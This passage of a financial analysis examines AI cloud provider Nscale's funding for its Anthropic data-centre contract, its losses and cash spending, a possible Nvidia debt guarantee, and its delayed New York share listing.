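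The Next Web also reported that Nscale had 831 MW of data-centre capacity in August and was working towards 10 GW. Even at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 25,000 running GPUs would need only about 50 MW, so most of the 831 MW must be capacity that Nscale was still building or had not yet filled with chips.

### The Anthropic data centre

Kobie (2026) noted in *Reports* in August that Anthropic's deal runs for six years and covers 460 MW at the Monarch campus. If Anthropic paid the full $44.6 billion evenly over that period, Nscale would receive about $7.4 billion a year.

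Before any of that arrives, Nscale has to put up the building and fill it with chips, which will take at least $30 billion of debt and equity, according to Eastmoney's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). That comes to about $65 million per megawatt, so $900 million would pay for about 14 of the 460 MW.

The estimate is high but broadly consistent with others. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion to $60 billion. At that rate, 460 MW would cost $23 billion to $28 billion. Newer chips cost more, and a remote campus may need its own power supply.

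At a cost of $30 billion, the deal leaves Nscale little room for error. In September, The Next Web reported that Nscale had given investors illustrative figures of $18.1 billion in annual revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted earnings, a margin of 75%. If the Anthropic contracts earned the same margin, they would bring in about $33.5 billion over six years after running costs. Subtracting the $30 billion cost would leave $3.5 billion for interest and profit. But if Nscale borrowed 80% of the $30 billion at 8%, first-year interest would be about $1.9 billion.

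This calculation is rough, because the margin is for the whole company and adjusted earnings leave out some costs. It also excludes the value of what Nscale would still own after six years. The chips would be old by then, but the building and its power connection could serve another customer for decades. Nscale's profit on the deal probably depends heavily on what it can earn from the site after Anthropic's six years.

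Nscale said in the September filing that nobody had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements, according to Rijo. The revolver was more than two months old by then, so Nscale evidently did not count it as funding for the project.

### Can Anthropic walk away?

Anthropic can end the deal if the financing is not in place by a set deadline. *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for this, which found it in Nscale's filings. Eastmoney, also citing the filings, adds that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to bring the project into service on time.

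Losing Anthropic would cut Nscale's signed and active contracts from $105.8 billion to about $61 billion, with Microsoft accounting for up to 72% of what remained. Nscale would also avoid most of the $30 billion bill, though it might still owe money to builders and chip suppliers. If Anthropic left before Nscale had spent much, Nscale would lose mainly future income, but if it left because of a late opening, Nscale could be left with a nearly finished building without a tenant and the debts that paid for it.

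Anthropic did not appear to want to leave the deal in October, when the two companies were discussing a second one, also worth about $45 billion, for another building on the campus. AI companies are short of computing power, and Anthropic could not easily find another 460 MW for 2028. Still, if Nscale missed the deadline and had to ask for more time, Anthropic could use its right to leave to demand a lower price in return.

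A second deal would raise Nscale's contract total to about $150 billion but also widen the funding gap. If the second building cost as much as the first, Nscale would have to find another $30 billion, and the revolver would cover 1.5% of the combined cost. Eastmoney reports that Nscale expects to deliver up to 2 GW at Monarch by the first half of 2028. At the first building's cost per megawatt, 2 GW would cost about $130 billion. Later buildings may be cheaper because they can share power lines and roads, and some customers may bring their own chips, but the total would still far exceed anything Nscale has raised.

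### Nvidia's possible guarantee

Nvidia may help close the gap. Dina reports, citing The Information, that at the end of October Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of Nscale's debt for the Anthropic building. The two companies had not signed anything, and the terms could still change.

The proposal is a residual value guarantee. If Nscale stopped paying for construction, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the site and help look for a buyer and another tenant. The guarantee would give lenders less reason to worry about being left with an empty building in West Virginia.

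Nvidia's guarantee would cover the value of the building, but chips and networking usually make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. Nscale would still have to finance that equipment, with loans backed mainly by Anthropic's payments.

The talks suggest that Anthropic's signature is not enough for lenders at this scale. A guarantee would also make Nscale more dependent on Nvidia. When Huang resigned on 12 November, investors and founders expected Nvidia to make fewer deals, and The Information named Nscale as a company that depended on Nvidia continuing to invest, according to Dina. That risk has eased since Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

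### How much of the loss is cash?

Nscale's losses are much larger than its revenue, but both are changing quickly. The third-quarter figures below are the preliminary nine-month results minus the first-half results. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| 2026 | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 | 166.9 | 307.5 |
| Net loss | 1,020 | about 670 | about 1,690 |

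Nscale earned more revenue in the third quarter than in the first half. Its net loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $7.30 to about $4.

The net loss overstates the cash Nscale used to run the business. About $457 million of the first-half loss came from changes in fair value, the estimated market value of something a company owns or owes. For example, if investors pay a company $100 million for a right to future shares, and those shares later become worth $180 million, the company may have to record the extra $80 million as a loss even though it has paid no cash.

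Nscale sold rights of this kind in October 2025, and its valuation rose steeply before the investors received their shares in March 2026. Those rights probably caused much of the charge. Fair-value changes of this size would also help explain why the nine-month net loss was about twice the $837.5 million operating loss.

Without the fair-value changes, the first-half loss was about $563 million, or $94 million a month. The operating loss for the nine months was about $93 million a month. These figures include some costs that use no cash at the time, such as depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life. They exclude the cost of buying that equipment, which is by far the larger expense for a company building data centres.

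### How long would $900 million last?

Nscale's debt and cash give a rough idea of its total spending. Its debt rose by $5.38 billion in the third quarter, and it ended the quarter with $3.58 billion in cash. If it started the quarter with no cash, it spent about $1.8 billion, or $600 million a month, and any cash it did have would make that figure higher.

The estimate covers everything Nscale paid for, including buildings, chips, wages and any companies it bought, less what it received from customers. It would be too high if part of the new debt brought in no cash. For example, Nscale may have taken on the debts of a company it acquired, or recorded its convertible notes at more than investors paid for them. But several hundred million dollars a month is plausible for a company that had just started drawing on loans for chips in several countries.

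The table shows how long a fully drawn revolver would last at three rates of spending. The last row spreads the $30 billion for Anthropic evenly from December 2026 to June 2028.

| What the revolver pays for | Monthly cost | How long $900 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating losses at the 2026 average | $93 million | Almost 10 months |
| All of Nscale's net spending, at the third-quarter rate | At least $600 million | 6 or 7 weeks at most |
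| The Anthropic data centre alone | About $1.6 billion | Between 2 and 3 weeks |

The revolver could cover nearly ten months of losses if Nscale stopped building, but while it keeps building, the money is enough to pay some deposits or carry a site through a short delay. Nscale will owe far more for Monarch in the months when the chips arrive, and paying for them from the revolver could use it up in days.

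Nscale had earlier said its existing resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need additional funding in 2027, according to Eastmoney. Dobler (2026), in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, also reports this need from the prospectus.

Nscale's warning that it will need more capital would mean little on its own, because almost every fast-growing company tells investors the same thing. The dropped 12-month assurance is stronger evidence. Nscale had $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September and, if it had not drawn on the revolver, could borrow another $900 million from the banks. It evidently did not expect that money to cover its plans through 2027.

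Nscale can postpone much of its building, so this does not mean it is about to run out of money. But it could lose the Anthropic contracts if it postpones work at Monarch, so it has less freedom to save cash than a company without such deadlines.

### Do the unbuilt sites undercut the contract total?

Critics think investors should give the $105.8 billion much less weight than Nscale does. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* acknowledges the company's rapid growth and large backlog, but calls it "puny" and a relatively new entrant among neoclouds. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) also calls Nscale's potential untested.

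The critics are right that a signed contract is worth little until Nscale has somewhere to put the chips, because even a take-or-pay customer owes nothing for capacity that does not exist. Loughton, the English site that Microsoft dropped over its power supply, is an example. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) treated that loss as a threat to the share sale. Nscale has since met building obstacles in Norway too, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026). Norway matters more than Loughton because Nscale plans more capacity there and has a $790 million loan to repay.

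Nscale's illustrative revenue of $18.1 billion a year depends on the same unbuilt sites and is 27 times the third-quarter rate. At $18.1 billion a year, the $103.4 billion of contracts Nscale had at the end of August would last a little under six years, about the length of the Anthropic deal. The figure therefore looks like an estimate of what Nscale would earn with nearly every contract running at once. It indicates how large a business Nscale wants to become but doesn't measure the likelihood of reaching that size.

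Nscale says that signed customer contracts let it raise the money to build. A lender that expects years of payments from a strong customer will finance the chips needed to earn them. Nscale's best evidence is the two American loans it closed on 31 August, both of which it said received investment-grade ratings with stable outlooks.

The two loans show that the method works for some sites, but it is less certain to work at Monarch. They total about $3 billion, a tenth of what the Anthropic data centre needs. Lenders also have to trust a different customer. The larger loan is paying for equipment in Texas, where Nscale said in October 2025 that it would install about 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft. Anthropic is much younger than Microsoft and has a shorter record of paying its bills.

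The contract total is good evidence of customer demand but weak evidence of what Nscale will earn. The active part, $6.4 billion, is a safer guide to income over the next few years. Its growth from $0.5 billion also counts against the view that Nscale signs contracts without delivering. But the critics' main point still holds, because Nscale has so far delivered at a scale of tens of megawatts and now has to deliver hundreds at a single site.

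### Where the share sale stands

Nscale has put off its New York listing until 2027. On 10 November The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a pause until the new year, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale still amended its filing two days later. By early December there was little doubt about the delay. Eastmoney, relaying a media report of 3 December, cites unnamed people familiar with the plans as saying that Nscale is considering a first-quarter listing, most likely in March, though the date could still move earlier or later.

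The main reason seems to be price. Investors lost some confidence in AI building projects during the autumn, and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two neoclouds already listed, fell sharply in November. Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion.

Even the lower range, $16 billion to $19 billion, is above Nscale's March 2026 valuation of $14.6 billion, but existing shareholders might not gain. Nscale has since sold $3.36 billion of notes that convert into shares at a discount when it lists. At a 15% discount, the noteholders would receive shares worth about $4 billion. If the range includes those shares, the other shares would be worth about $12 billion to $15 billion, which could be less than in March.

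A lower valuation also makes raising equity more expensive. To raise $3 billion, Nscale would have to give new investors 9% of the company at a valuation of $30 billion before the sale, 14% at $19 billion, and almost 16% at $16 billion. Managers who expect the market to recover therefore have a good reason to wait, if they have enough money.

### What the delay means for funding

If lenders financed 80% of the Anthropic data centre, Nscale would need about $6 billion of its own. The delayed share sale might have raised $3 billion, half of that amount. The revolver could supply at most 15% of it, and project lenders often refuse to count borrowed money as the owner's contribution.

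A listing would also give Nscale access to a wider range of debt, according to Eastmoney's sources. Until Nscale lists, its convertible notes remain debt, which makes it look riskier to the lenders it needs for Monarch.

Nscale can probably wait until March if it keeps spending at about the rate estimated above. Six months at $600 million a month would use $3.6 billion, about as much as Nscale held in cash on 30 September. It also expected another $1 billion from Nvidia in November and had not drawn all of its chip and site loans. On those assumptions, Nscale might not need the revolver before the listing.

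Nscale's finances would be much tighter if it started building at full speed for Anthropic, or if the listing slipped again. A share sale in March would probably have to include audited full-year accounts for 2026, so investors would see a full year of losses and any further delays at the sites. To save money, chief operating officer Justin Osofsky has already slowed hiring until the listing is complete, Eastmoney reports. This will save little compared with the cost of construction. The financing deadline in the Anthropic contracts also limits how long Nscale can wait for a better share price.
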